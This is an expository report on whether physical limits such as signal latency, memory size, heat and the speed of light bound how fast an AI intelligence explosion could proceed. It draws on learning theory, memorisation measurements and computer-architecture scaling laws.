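# Do Physical Limits Such as Latency and Memory Growth Bound the Speed of an Intelligence Explosion?

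## The argument in outline, and the scenario it is aimed at

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, so that progress accelerates. The British statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design still better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

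This becomes an explosion only if it repeats. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes a first system creating a second, which creates a third, each better at AI research than the one before. An improvement cycle is one round of this process, in which a system designs, builds and tests a better successor or a better version of itself. Ord calls the calendar time per cycle the "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. AI already does small parts of the work. Ord's examples include discovering a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helping to write the code for new AI systems.

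### The dispute over speed

Good's passage gives no time scale, and later writers have proposed very different ones. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) distinguishes three scenarios. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain in ability requires exponentially more computing power, and self-improvement stalls. In an "intelligence combustion", AI systems join the world economy as additional workers, and growth shifts gradually to a higher rate. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. In an "intelligence explosion" proper, the first system that can keep building on its own improvements becomes vastly more intelligent in a short time, well before the rest of the world can catch up. Yudkowsky defends this last scenario, and he and Hanson debate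 it in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is a colloquial name for such an explosion, which is more formally called a hard takeoff.

A hard takeoff, in this report, is an intelligence explosion that goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in hours, days or at most weeks. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a slow takeoff of decades or centuries, a moderate one of months or years and a fast one of minutes to days, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*. His scale leaves a gap between days and months, and this report counts weeks as fast, which favours the scenario by allowing it more time. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who thinks the scenario possible but unlikely, describes it in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* as a jump from the ability of a single human to that of a whole civilisation in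 "days or hours".

An intelligence explosion that took two years would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale, so ruling out a hard takeoff would not rule it out.

Bostrom models the speed of takeoff with a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The ratio of the two has no separate term for time spent waiting, which is what the physical argument against a hard takeoff is about. If a research team (human or artificial) has plenty of talent and an easy problem but has to wait for results, the wait can only be counted as a kind of recalcitrance.

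### Latency, bandwidth, throughput and sequential dependence

The argument uses four terms from computer engineering, all of which can be illustrated by chess played by post. Latency is the delay between asking for a result or a piece of data and getting it. If a letter takes three days to arrive and both players answer immediately, six days pass between sending a move and reading the reply. Bandwidth is the amount of data that a connection can move per second, whatever the delay, and corresponds to the number of letters that the postal service can carry in a day. Throughput is the total work finished per second over all tasks running at once, like the number of moves that a player with a hundred simultaneous games completes per week. Sequential dependence means that a step cannot start until the result of an earlier step is known, just as a player cannot sensibly choose her twelfth move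 in a game before she has seen the answer to her eleventh.

A game of forty moves takes 240 days on these terms. Bigger mail vans would not shorten it, and playing a hundred games in parallel would multiply throughput by a hundred but leave each game 240 days long. The game would finish sooner if the opponent lived nearer, if one player won in fewer moves, or if the players posted conditional replies ("if you take the bishop, I take back"), which save a round of letters whenever the guess is right. Computer engineers have counterparts to all of these remedies, so a delay is not necessarily fixed just because extra hardware does not remove it.

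### The premises

The physical argument has no single canonical text. Its parts come from complexity theory, from computer engineering and from online debates about AI, and laid end to end they run like this:

1. Better learning needs more memory. A system that learns more about the world has to store more of it, and needs more working space while it learns.
2. More memory fills more space. Every stored bit takes up some room, and engineers can shrink that room only so far.
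3. Signals take longer to cross more space. Nothing outruns light, so the time needed to fetch a piece of data from a far corner of the memory goes up as the memory grows.
4. Some steps of learning and reasoning must wait for the results of earlier steps.
5. Parallel hardware cannot remove that waiting. Extra processors let more tasks run at once, but they cannot start a step whose input does not exist yet.
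6. So each improvement cycle has a shortest possible length.

Premises 1 to 3 concern the length of a single delay, and premises 4 and 5 are meant to show that the delays add up. The argument is unusual because the limit it proposes is a side effect of improvement itself. A better learner is larger, and a larger learner takes longer over each step. Most other proposed limits on an intelligence explosion lie outside the machine, in chip factories or laboratories.

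Cannell combines several of these claims. He treats powerful learning as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable explanation of the data and would need unlimited computation to carry out exactly. He observes that delay becomes more of a problem as circuits get larger. He also argues that each step of self-improvement requires a new training cycle, and he uses the world's stock of high-end chips to bound the length of that cycle. This bound depends on the amount of computation in a training run and not on the speed of light, so someone could accept his estimate and reject premise 3 as irrelevant in practice, or the other way round.

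Premise 6 also falls short of the conclusion that critics of hard takeoff want, because none of the premises includes a unit of time. Suppose that the climb from human level to far beyond it takes ten cycles. If the shortest possible cycle lasts one second, the whole climb could take ten seconds, and the limit would not prevent a hard takeoff. If the shortest possible cycle lasts a month, the climb takes at least ten months, which rules out a hard takeoff. The argument therefore requires numbers for both the length of the shortest cycle and how many cycles the climb takes.

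### A ceiling, a limit on thinking and a limit on improving

Writers who appeal to physical limits often conflate limits on how capable a system can become, how fast it can think, and how fast it can improve. Evidence for one of these limits is often poor evidence for another.

The most popular of these arguments is that intelligence has a ceiling. In a mailing-list exchange titled *Limiting factor to the Intelligence Singularity?*, Resch (2023) infers a physical bound on intelligence from the physicist Seth Lloyd's limits on computing speed and memory density. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy similarly lists the ultimate limits of computation among the arguments against self-improving software, though he grants that we are obviously far from running out of matter to build computers with. A ceiling can also come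 from the available tasks rather than from physics. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a world that consists only of games of tic-tac-toe. Perfect play is easy to learn there, so no amount of extra computing speed could produce an intelligence explosion.

The real world is much richer than tic-tac-toe, and a ceiling on intelligence does almost nothing to rule out a hard takeoff, because it limits how capable a system can become and not how quickly it gets there. Yampolskiy himself says in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that the limits exist but may lie so far beyond practical reach that they make no difference to whether progress looks explosive. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the room for improvement from better software alone at about 13 orders of magnitude. A reader of the forum post *What are the limits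 of superintelligence?* replied that it showed convincingly that limits exist but showed nothing to exclude a takeoff lasting one second. That seems right, since a ceiling would block a hard takeoff only if it were just above human level. Hutter raises that possibility but doubts it.

Claims about thinking speed are more relevant. Sebastian Benthall argues in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) that a system can search for faster algorithms but can never compute faster than its hardware allows, though he concedes that a system able to improve its own hardware could become faster. Cannell's earlier essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* considers how the speed of light would constrain a fast mind. A mind like the brain but a million times faster would experience a subjective year about every thirty seconds, and light would seem to it to travel at 300 metres per second, roughly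 the speed of a jetliner. Messages to distant computers would take a subjective day or two. For a billionfold speed-up, with circuits running at 100 gigahertz, Cannell calculates that light travels 3 centimetres per clock cycle and concludes that the core of a unified mind would have to fit into a desktop computer case. The correct distance is 3 millimetres, a tenth of his figure, which makes the size constraint tighter.

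Even so, this limit only constrains how large and fast a mind can be at once, and it allows for minds a million times faster than ours. But fast thought does not guarantee fast improvement. Hutter separates a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion for a related reason. If an agent speeds up and its surroundings do not, it has more time to reflect on each observation but gets fewer observations per unit of its own time, and there may be a limit to how much it can learn by reflecting on them. The writer Kevin Kelly, whose objection *Superintelligence 6* reports, expects slower processes to soon hold up progress from faster thought. For example, if a mind designs its successor in a minute but then waits three months for a training run, each generation still takes about three months.

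So a case against hard takeoff needs the third claim, that the speed of improvement is limited. Ord distinguishes a limit on capability from a limit on how quickly capability can grow. He considers a minimum generation time a particularly likely source of a limit on growth speed, and he works out mathematically which growth curves such a minimum permits.

Yudkowsky illustrates how much the length of a cycle matters with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, though he warns that he does not mean it as an argument by analogy. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late, from the further breakdown of fission products, and the reaction would have died away without them. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same factor of 1.0006, the level would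 have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times as fast. The delay alone made the reaction slow enough for Enrico Fermi to stop it after 28 minutes, whereas nobody could have stopped the faster one by hand.

Some critics assert a limit on the speed of improvement without giving a mechanism. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, for example, dismisses a takeoff of days or hours on the grounds that scientific and engineering projects do not work on such time scales. This is hard to dispute for projects run by humans, but it leaves open whether they are slow because of the work itself or because humans are doing it. The physical argument is meant to show that some of the slowness would remain even without humans.

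A physical limit bounds the speed of an intelligence explosion only if it applies to every route that could take AI far past human level. Ord notes that the feedback loops in AI development range from decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, to months, for a better way of training a model from scratch, to seconds, for a redesign of the scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and steers its work. It is easy to prove that the slow loops are slow, but this does not help much, since an AI trying to improve quickly would use the fast ones. A critic must also show that the fast loops stop producing improvements before they take a system far past human level. Ord expects that they would, because a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, but this is a judgement about AI engineering and does not follow from any theorem about memory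 or the speed of light.

The opposing view begins with the speed of electronics. Good already expected electronics to beat the brain's pulse rate by "say a million", in a passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces. Such hardware can run sequential steps very quickly, and Yudkowsky counts higher processing speed among the advantages that human researchers never had. He argues that an AI could also rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on far more computers, and so reinvest each gain quickly without first building a chip factory.

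## How much memory learning needs

Premise 1 of the physical argument is that better learning needs more memory. Its most dramatic support comes from the theory of ideal prediction, where the memory required can double with each added bit of complexity. Theorems and measurements about learners that could actually exist give far smaller figures. They also show that extra memory can make learning much faster, a point the argument omits.

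### The ideal learner

Solomonoff induction, the ideal that Cannell invokes, goes back to work that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Picture a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it a program made of coin flips. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define the prior probability of some data x as the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

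M(x) = sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here |p| is the length of the program in bits. A 10-bit program that reproduces the data gets a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth, so the shorter program counts 1,024 times as much. To find the probability that a given symbol comes next, the learner divides M for the data followed by that symbol by M for the data alone. Programs that contradict an observation drop out of the sum, and the weights of the remaining programs determine the forecast.

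In theory, the Solomonoff learner predicts extremely well, even though it starts out knowing nothing. If some computer program could generate the process behind the data, and a predictor that already knows that process has a total loss of L, then the Solomonoff learner's expected loss is at most L plus a term of the order of the square root of L.

However, no computer can carry out the method. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may still print the right data later, or it may run forever. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine which, so the learner can never finish computing the sum.

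A finite version avoids this by capping both the programs' length, at n bits, and their running time. There are about 2^(n+1) strings of up to n bits, so a learner that keeps a running weight for each hypothesis must store on the order of 2^n numbers. For n = 30, that is about two billion weights, which a good laptop can hold. For n = 100, the length of about a dozen characters of text, it is about 2.5 × 10^30. If AI had to learn this way, it would almost immediately need more memory than any conceivable machine could have.

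Solomonoff's prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) proposes a computable alternative that penalises long running times as well as long programs. It defines this prior through a search procedure called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, every program of length |p| up to i may run for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so in phase 20 a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 19-bit program gets two. Each phase counts half as much as the one before. Filan and colleagues show that a program which takes t steps has a weight of 2^(−2|p|)/t, up to a constant factor, so a program of the same length that takes twice as long counts half as much. Very slow programs contribute so little that the learner can leave them out of the sum and still bound its error.

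The speed prior still takes a lot of computation. Filan and colleagues prove that computing it takes at most exponential time, but that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in general. When some program generates the data in polynomial time, computing the prior also takes only polynomial time, and the number of wrong predictions grows only with the logarithm of the length of the data. Much of the computation in ideal learning therefore goes to considering very slow explanations. But the polynomial bound has a large constant factor. FAST gives time to all the shorter programs before it reaches the one that generates the data, so the work roughly doubles with each extra bit in that program.

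### A proved requirement: learning parities

The best mathematical evidence for premise 1 concerns a much simpler task called parity learning. A learner tries to find a hidden random string of n bits from examples. Each example is another random string of n bits and an answer bit, which is 0 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is even, and 1 if it is odd. For instance, if the hidden string is 1011 and the example string is 1110, both have a 1 in two positions, the first and third, so the answer bit is 0.

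There are two obvious ways to solve this, and they trade memory against examples. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, treats each example as one equation in n unknown bits. According to *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017), about n + 1 examples are usually enough, but the learner needs (n + 1)² bits to hold them. Brute force needs little more than n bits because it holds one candidate at a time, checking it against fresh examples until one contradicts it and then moving on to the next. There are 2^n candidates, so it uses an exponential number of examples.

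Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that any algorithm with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples, which rules out a compromise with moderate memory and moderately many examples. Jacob Steinhardt, Gregory Valiant and Stefan Wager had conjectured a result of this kind. Before Raz, nobody had a non-trivial lower bound on the number of examples for any learning problem, even for a learner whose memory could hold only one example.

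The core of the proof is a counting argument. A learner with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m different states. To reach any particular state that narrows the hidden string down substantially, the learner must receive many examples that happen to fit the equations recorded in that state. Each such coincidence is exponentially unlikely, and the probability of all of them occurring is about 2^(−cn²) for some constant c. The learner therefore needs on the order of 2^(cn²) such states to have a fair chance of ending in any of them, which takes cn² bits. Raz first proves this for learners whose states correspond neatly to sets of equations, and most of the paper shows that other learners can do no better.

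For n = 1,000, the bound is 1,000²/25 = 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, about two pages of plain text. Gaussian elimination needs about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, and Raz mentions a variant that needs about n²/4 bits, or 31 kilobytes. Brute force needs little more than 125 bytes but has about 10^301 candidates to test. The theorem guarantees that the number of examples grows exponentially with n for a learner with less memory than the bound, but it gives no figure for n = 1,000. By the same formula, a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory would fall below the bound only for hidden strings of more than four million bits.

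The theorem therefore shows that some learning is infeasible without memory quadratic in the size of the problem. It does not support the idea that memory must grow exponentially. It also holds only under certain conditions, one of which is that the learner cannot look at an example again unless it has stored it. Raz notes that the known trade-offs between time and memory are far weaker when an algorithm can consult its input freely. But some memory requirement remains even when learners can go through the data twice. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes a result by Sumegha Garg, Raz and Avishay Tal that such learners still need a number of examples exponential in the square root of n if their memory grows more slowly than n^1.5.

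The learner also cannot choose its examples. If it could, it would ask about the string 1000…0 to learn the first hidden bit, then 0100…0 to learn the second, and after n questions it would have the whole string in n bits of memory. An AI system that designs its own experiments is therefore in a better position than Raz's learner, although real experiments rarely give such clear answers.

### How many bits a language model stores per parameter

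Researchers have no equally general theorem for language models, but they have measured how much a model can store in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They usually train the model on random data, which contain no patterns, so it can reduce its errors only by memorising.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on up to 49,920 invented facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", with the pairings drawn at random. They then searched for the smallest network that could recall every fact in a set. For every set of at least 1,560 facts, that network stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, counting all parameters.

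The network's total memory grew roughly in line with the number of facts, even though the paper's headline result is that the network's width had to grow only with the logarithm of that number. The width is the length of the vectors the network works with, and about 19 was enough for the largest set of facts. Total memory grew faster because the network also needs a table with one vector for each name, and that table grows in proportion to the number of names. At the largest size, the table held 99% of all the parameters.

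Other measurements from 2026 give a somewhat wider range. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. These stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when the researchers updated all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters. Part of the spread comes from training length, since runs of 16,000 steps gave figures 14% to 34% lower than runs sixteen times as long. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter for a family of small transformers trained to memorise random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses 2 to 4 bits per parameter as its working range.

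*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known estimate, 3.6 bits per parameter for models in the GPT family. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits hold no additional knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* (Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, 2024) gives 2 bits per parameter for models trained on each fact about 1,000 times. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, more than the paper's estimate for English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

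These numbers support premise 1 in a mild form. A model that has to store ten times as many unrelated facts needs about ten times as many parameters. A trillion parameters at 2 to 4 bits each can hold 250 to 500 gigabytes. In theory, a network could use far fewer parameters. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Tokio Kajitsuka and Issei Sato (the paper gives the first name as Takumi) that about √N parameters are enough for N facts. This would not save much memory, because no method can store N random facts in fewer bits than they contain, so each parameter would have to hold more bits.

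### From the ideal learner to a feasible one

The argument needs a step from "optimal learning needs vast memory" to "AI must slow down", and the weakest part of that step is the assumption that AI must learn optimally. To speed up AI research, an AI system only has to do better than its predecessor, not predict as well as Solomonoff induction.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a LessWrong post by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain, argues that there are probably mathematical limits on how fast anything can learn. It disputes Yudkowsky's old claim that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. The post distinguishes what follows from the data in principle from what a system can work out in practice. For example, the shortest route through two hundred cities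 follows from the map, but no known method is guaranteed to find it without an enormous amount of work in the worst case. The writer thinks learning is similar, because a system has to build its inferences one after another and can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it already has. If its designers build that knowledge in, they must have got it from somewhere too. He concludes that training an AI system will always be slow and wasteful, though he expects superintelligence to be possible.

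Several readers objected in the comments. One asked what "slow" meant and compared to what, and the author conceded that he had no rigorous answer. Another recalled that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself, was given the rules of chess and in an afternoon rediscovered about 400 years of human theory and became the strongest player in history. The author responded to examples of this kind by pointing out that millions of games amount to a lot of processing. But AlphaZero did that processing in an afternoon.

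A third commenter agreed that learning has limits but suspected that they lie far above human performance. He noted that there are also limits on how fast a computer can multiply, but said he still would not bet on all of human civilisation in a multiplication contest against a ZX81, a home computer from 1981.

In the exchange most relevant to memory, one reader pointed out that a learner can track a limited number of promising hypotheses, rather than just one or all of them, as engineers do in particle filtering. The computation needed per decision then grows at least in proportion to the number tracked, while each additional hypothesis helps less. The author replied that the promising hypotheses still have to be found. That is fair, but it concerns processing and does not restore the need to store 2^n weights.

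One commenter claimed that neural networks trained in the ordinary way are already an efficient approximation to Solomonoff induction, because a large network in effect tests a great many small circuits at once. A sceptic replied that a network of fixed size lacks the capacity for some simple tasks that a short program can do, such as adding one to a binary number of any length. This is a fair objection to the theoretical equivalence, but it matters little for the speed of AI progress, since neural networks evidently learn a great deal without a weight for every possible program.

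Real data are also far more orderly than the data in these theorems. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise individual examples until their capacity is full, and then increasingly learn general patterns instead. A model that can do arithmetic does not need to store the answer to every sum. Basareh and colleagues saw the same effect on a smaller scale. When they added regularities to their invented facts (if A is a sibling of B, then B is a sibling of A), smaller networks were enough for sets of 360 or more facts. But this depended on careful tuning. When the researchers adjusted only the learning rate and the batch size, networks needed the same width for orderly facts as for random ones.

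Not every kind of order helps. According to *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces*, Raz's bound for parities also holds when the hidden string is mostly zeros, so even a simple answer can be hard to find with a small memory. Still, inborn structure can be compact. Commenters on the LessWrong post noted that toddlers learn from far fewer examples than language models do, even though the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte. The post's author was surprised by this, and added that the cell machinery that turns DNA into a person may hold further information.

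### Trading memory for time, and time for memory

A computation that seems to need a large memory can often use less by recomputing results instead of storing them. In the finite version of Solomonoff induction, for example, a learner could run the 2^(n+1) programs one at a time whenever it needs a prediction, adding up the weights as it goes. It would then need memory only for the data, a running total and the current program. But for n = 100, at a billion billion programs per second, each prediction would take about 80,000 years.

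Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved how far such savings can go in general for multitape Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes on several tapes. Anything such a machine can compute in t steps, another can compute using memory on the order of √(t log t). John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant had proved the previous best bound, t/log t, fifty years earlier. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the new bound is about six million memory cells and the old one is about 25 billion.

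Williams divides the computation into blocks of b steps. Each block depends on the results of only a few earlier blocks, so the dependencies form a tree about t/b levels deep, with the final result at the root. Storing a block of intermediate results for every level would take about b × t/b = t cells and save no memory. Williams instead uses a recent algorithm by James Cook and Ian Mertz that reuses the same working memory at every level. It needs space for a few blocks, plus a little bookkeeping per level. A larger b makes the blocks bigger and the tree shallower, and the total memory is smallest when b is about √(t log t).

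The theorem refutes the idea that a long computation must use a correspondingly large working memory, but it is only a limited objection to the physical argument because it limits memory and not running time. The procedure recomputes the same blocks repeatedly, and because the repetitions multiply at each level of the tree, the running time can grow exponentially with the tree's depth. Nobody would speed up an AI system that way, so a critic of hard takeoff can reply that an AI trying to improve quickly would still want the memory. The theorem also reduces only the working memory, which does not include the input. If a model's stored knowledge is part of the input, it takes up as much room as before. Williams also does not know how to extend the result to all random-access machines, which resemble real computers more closely, although it does carry over when the order of memory accesses is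 easy to work out in advance.

That reply is right, because stored knowledge saves time. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, quantify this for tasks whose solutions a computer can check, such as proving a theorem or writing code that passes a set of tests. A system that knows nothing can solve any such task by trying out programs, but it may take 2^ℓ times as long as the best specialised solver, where ℓ is that solver's length in bits. Past experience helps by giving the system a shorter way to describe good solvers. In their main theorem, the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that the training data share with the solution. Each relevant bit can halve the search, so 30 relevant bits can make it about a billion times shorter.

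By contrast, a small, fast learner cannot keep what it has found out, so it must use its speed to relearn the same things. Each time the brute-force parity learner rejects a candidate, for example, it also discards everything the examples have taught it. For n = 1,000, Gaussian elimination uses about a thousand times as much memory but finishes after roughly a billion single-bit operations, which an ordinary processor completes in under a second. Even if each memory access took a million times longer, Gaussian elimination would still be faster than brute force by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

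This is a serious problem for anyone who argues from premise 1 to a slowdown. A larger memory may well take longer to access, but it can also reduce the number of steps, and the critic has to show that the slower access outweighs the saving in steps. That could happen once a system holds most of what is relevant to its task, because in Achille and Soatto's theorem only information shared with the solution shortens the search. Even then, a system need not consult its whole memory at every step. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, send each piece of input through only a few of their many sub-networks. *Physics of Language Models* reports that a model with 32 sub-networks used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet its storage capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3.

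## Why a larger memory takes longer to reach

When computer scientists estimate a program's running time, they usually assume that every memory access takes equally long, however large the memory is. Milani points out in *Efficient Execution of Sequential Instruction Streams by Physical Machines* that no physical machine can meet this assumption, because information has a limited density and travels at a limited speed. Together these limits let us write premises 2 and 3 of the physical argument as a formula.

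### The cube-root law

Picture a processor at the centre of a ball of memory with ρ bits in each cubic metre. N bits fill N/ρ cubic metres, so the radius of the ball is

R = (3N / 4πρ)^(1/3)

If a memory fills a sphere of radius R with the processor at its center, a request to the outermost bits and the reply take at least 2R/c, where c is the speed of light. At a fixed density, this minimum delay grows with the cube root of the memory's size, so it doubles when the memory becomes eight times as large and grows a hundredfold when the memory becomes a million times as large. Most of the memory is also far from the processor, with seven-eighths of it more than R/2 away.

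The limit on density matters as much as the limit on signal speed. *The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) considers a series of machines of size 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Infinitely many of them would fit in a row two units long, so if there were no smallest possible size, a computer could keep gaining parts without its signals ever having to travel more than two units.

*Non-Sequential Computation and Laws of Nature* (Vitanyi, 1986) used the law to argue that a tree of 2^n processors cannot find the best route for a travelling salesman in a time proportional to n. A book on chip design had claimed that it could, because each processor at the tips of the tree would have to check only one route. But the processors take up room, and however tightly an engineer packs them, the distance to the farthest one grows as 2^(n/3), so the running time is still exponential. If each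 processor fills a cubic micrometre, 2^100 of them form a ball with a radius of 6.7 kilometres, and light needs 22 microseconds to get from the centre to the edge. For 2^200 processors, light needs 2.8 days, ignoring the fact that gravity would crush the ball.

A learner that stored 2^n weights would face the same problem, but practical learners have much smaller memories, so access time that grows with the cube root of memory size slows them only a little.

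### The square-root law

The distance across many memories grows faster than the cube-root law implies. If the storage cells lie in a single flat layer, the layer's area is proportional to N and its width to √N. A memory that holds a thousand times as much is then about 32 times as wide, rather than ten times.

Heat can have the same effect on a solid block. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a survey of the physics of planet-sized and larger computers, considers a ball that gives off P watts per cubic metre. The heat grows with the volume, but the ball can radiate it only through its surface. Setting the two equal gives the largest radius that the ball can have:

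r = 3σT⁴ / P

Here T is the highest temperature the material can withstand, and σ is the constant that relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. At 1,000 kelvin, the radius limit is 170 kilometres if the memory produces one watt per cubic metre, but 17 centimetres if it produces a million watts per cubic metre. Beyond that radius, designers can add heat-producing parts only in proportion to the surface area, so the radius again grows as the square root of the number of parts. Coolant and external radiators raise this limit, as do reversible circuits, which avoid erasing information. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) finds that the performance of reversible circuits scales faster with size than that of ordinary circuits.

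Wires also take up space. Vitanyi analysed a network called the binary n-cube, in which each of 2^n processors has a direct connection to n others. If the wires have any thickness, they take up far more space than the processors, and the total volume grows at least as the 4/3 power of the number of processors. A machine of this kind with a thousand times as many processors is therefore at least 22 times as far across. For networks of N parts with only a few connections each, *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024) cites a general result that a three-dimensional layout needs wires no longer than about √N, whereas a flat layout may need wires proportional to N. In one of Sandberg's designs, a computer 9,000 kilometres in radius, the processors form a shell only 1,350 metres thick and connections fill the rest.

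### When more memory stops paying

Under the cube-root law, an eightfold increase in memory doubles the delay of each access, so it saves time only if it cuts the number of accesses by more than half. Gaussian elimination easily meets this condition.

*Memory access is O(N^[1/3])* (2025) gives an example in which using more memory made a program slower. Some cryptographic procedures work through a long input one bit at a time. A program can take 8 bits at once if it has stored the result for every combination of 8 bits, or 16 bits at once with a much larger table. In the post's example, the larger tables halved the number of steps but took up 8 gigabytes instead of 128 megabytes. For 64 times the memory, the law predicts that each access takes four times as long, so the program would take twice as long overall. The smaller tables were faster in practice because they fitted into the processor's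 cache, a small, fast memory close to the circuits that do the computing.

The same trade-off gives a whole computer a best size. Karp, Jansson and colleagues (2024), in *Supercomputers as a Continous Medium*, treat a supercomputer as a uniform block of material that computes, stores and transmits data everywhere. They add up three times:

running time = data to load / bandwidth + operations / computing speed + distance / c

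A larger block has more bandwidth and computing speed, so the first two terms shrink at least in proportion to its volume, while the third grows as the cube root of the volume. Past some point, a program runs faster if it leaves part of the machine idle.

If loading data takes negligible time and the answer depends on every part of the machine, the machine's best volume grows as the 3/4 power of the number of operations, and the running time grows only as the fourth root. Ten thousand times as much work then takes ten times as long, on a machine a thousand times as large. The fourth root arises because, in t clock ticks, signals can reach the answer from at most about t³ units, each of which can have done at most t steps, so at most about t⁴ steps can contribute. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) describes a 1988 analysis by Fisher that derives limits on parallel computers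 from the same assumptions, a grid of unlimited size and a finite signal speed.

Karp and colleagues conclude that some common scientific programs are rapidly approaching the point where the speed of light would limit even denser machines. One is the fast Fourier transform, in which every output depends on every input. Their model is optimistic about delay because it assumes that messages travel at the speed of light and never hold each other up. Even so, the limit still allows substantial growth, since the workload can grow ten-thousandfold for a tenfold increase in delay.

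### A brain and a data centre

The human brain shows that a mind can be capable despite long signal delays. A nerve signal that travels at 10 metres per second takes 10 milliseconds to cross a brain 10 centimetres wide. Light crosses a data centre 300 metres wide in one microsecond, a ten-thousandth of that time. The machine would have to be 3,000 kilometres wide for light to take as long as the nerve signal. Nerve fibres vary in speed, and with Sandberg's figure of 100 metres per second the equivalent machine is 300 kilometres wide.

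Sandberg also makes an estimate for the mind as a whole, which in humans works on a scale of hundreds of milliseconds. He calculates that an artificial mind running at human speed could extend over 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the diameter of the Earth, before delays slowed it down. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, similarly argues that the distance between an agent's main computing elements limits how quickly it can respond as a unit. He attributes the brain's response time of about 100 milliseconds to its size and the speed of its signals.

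But a fast computer has more to do in a microsecond than a neuron does. Sandberg therefore compares the delay with the system's own pace:

S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

S is the number of steps a component could take while a signal crosses the system. It is about 1 for the brain, whose neurons have a cycle of about a millisecond, and 1,000 for the 300-metre data centre if its processors take a billion steps per second. A signal therefore crosses the data centre in far less time than it crosses the brain, but a processor could take far more steps during the crossing than a neuron could. Seth Lloyd uses nearly the same ratio in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* to measure how parallel a computer is, since parts that are many steps apart have to do most of their work independently.

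Sandberg sketches three enormous computers for which S is very large:

| System | Size | Signal delay | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 0.1 m | 1 ms | about 1 |
| "Zeus", a ball of nearly solid diamond-like material | 9,000 km in radius | 0.03 s from centre to surface | 4 × 10^10 |
| "Uranos", a swarm of machines around a star | as wide as the Earth's orbit | 660 s on average | 7 × 10^14 |
| "Chronos", a ball of quark matter | 100 km | 0.3 ms | 3 × 10^20 |

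Chronos has by far the highest S, although signals cross it faster than they cross the brain. Its parts work at the pace of nuclear reactions, so they complete an immense number of steps in the third of a millisecond that a signal takes to cross it. A high S therefore does not mean that a system is slow.

### The subjective speed of light

Cannell's *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* describes the same effect from the point of view of a fast mind. If a mind runs k times faster than a human one, a delay of t seconds seems to last k × t seconds, and light seems to travel at c/k. A signal crossing the 300-metre data centre would take one subjective second at a millionfold speed-up and nearly 17 subjective minutes at a billionfold speed-up.

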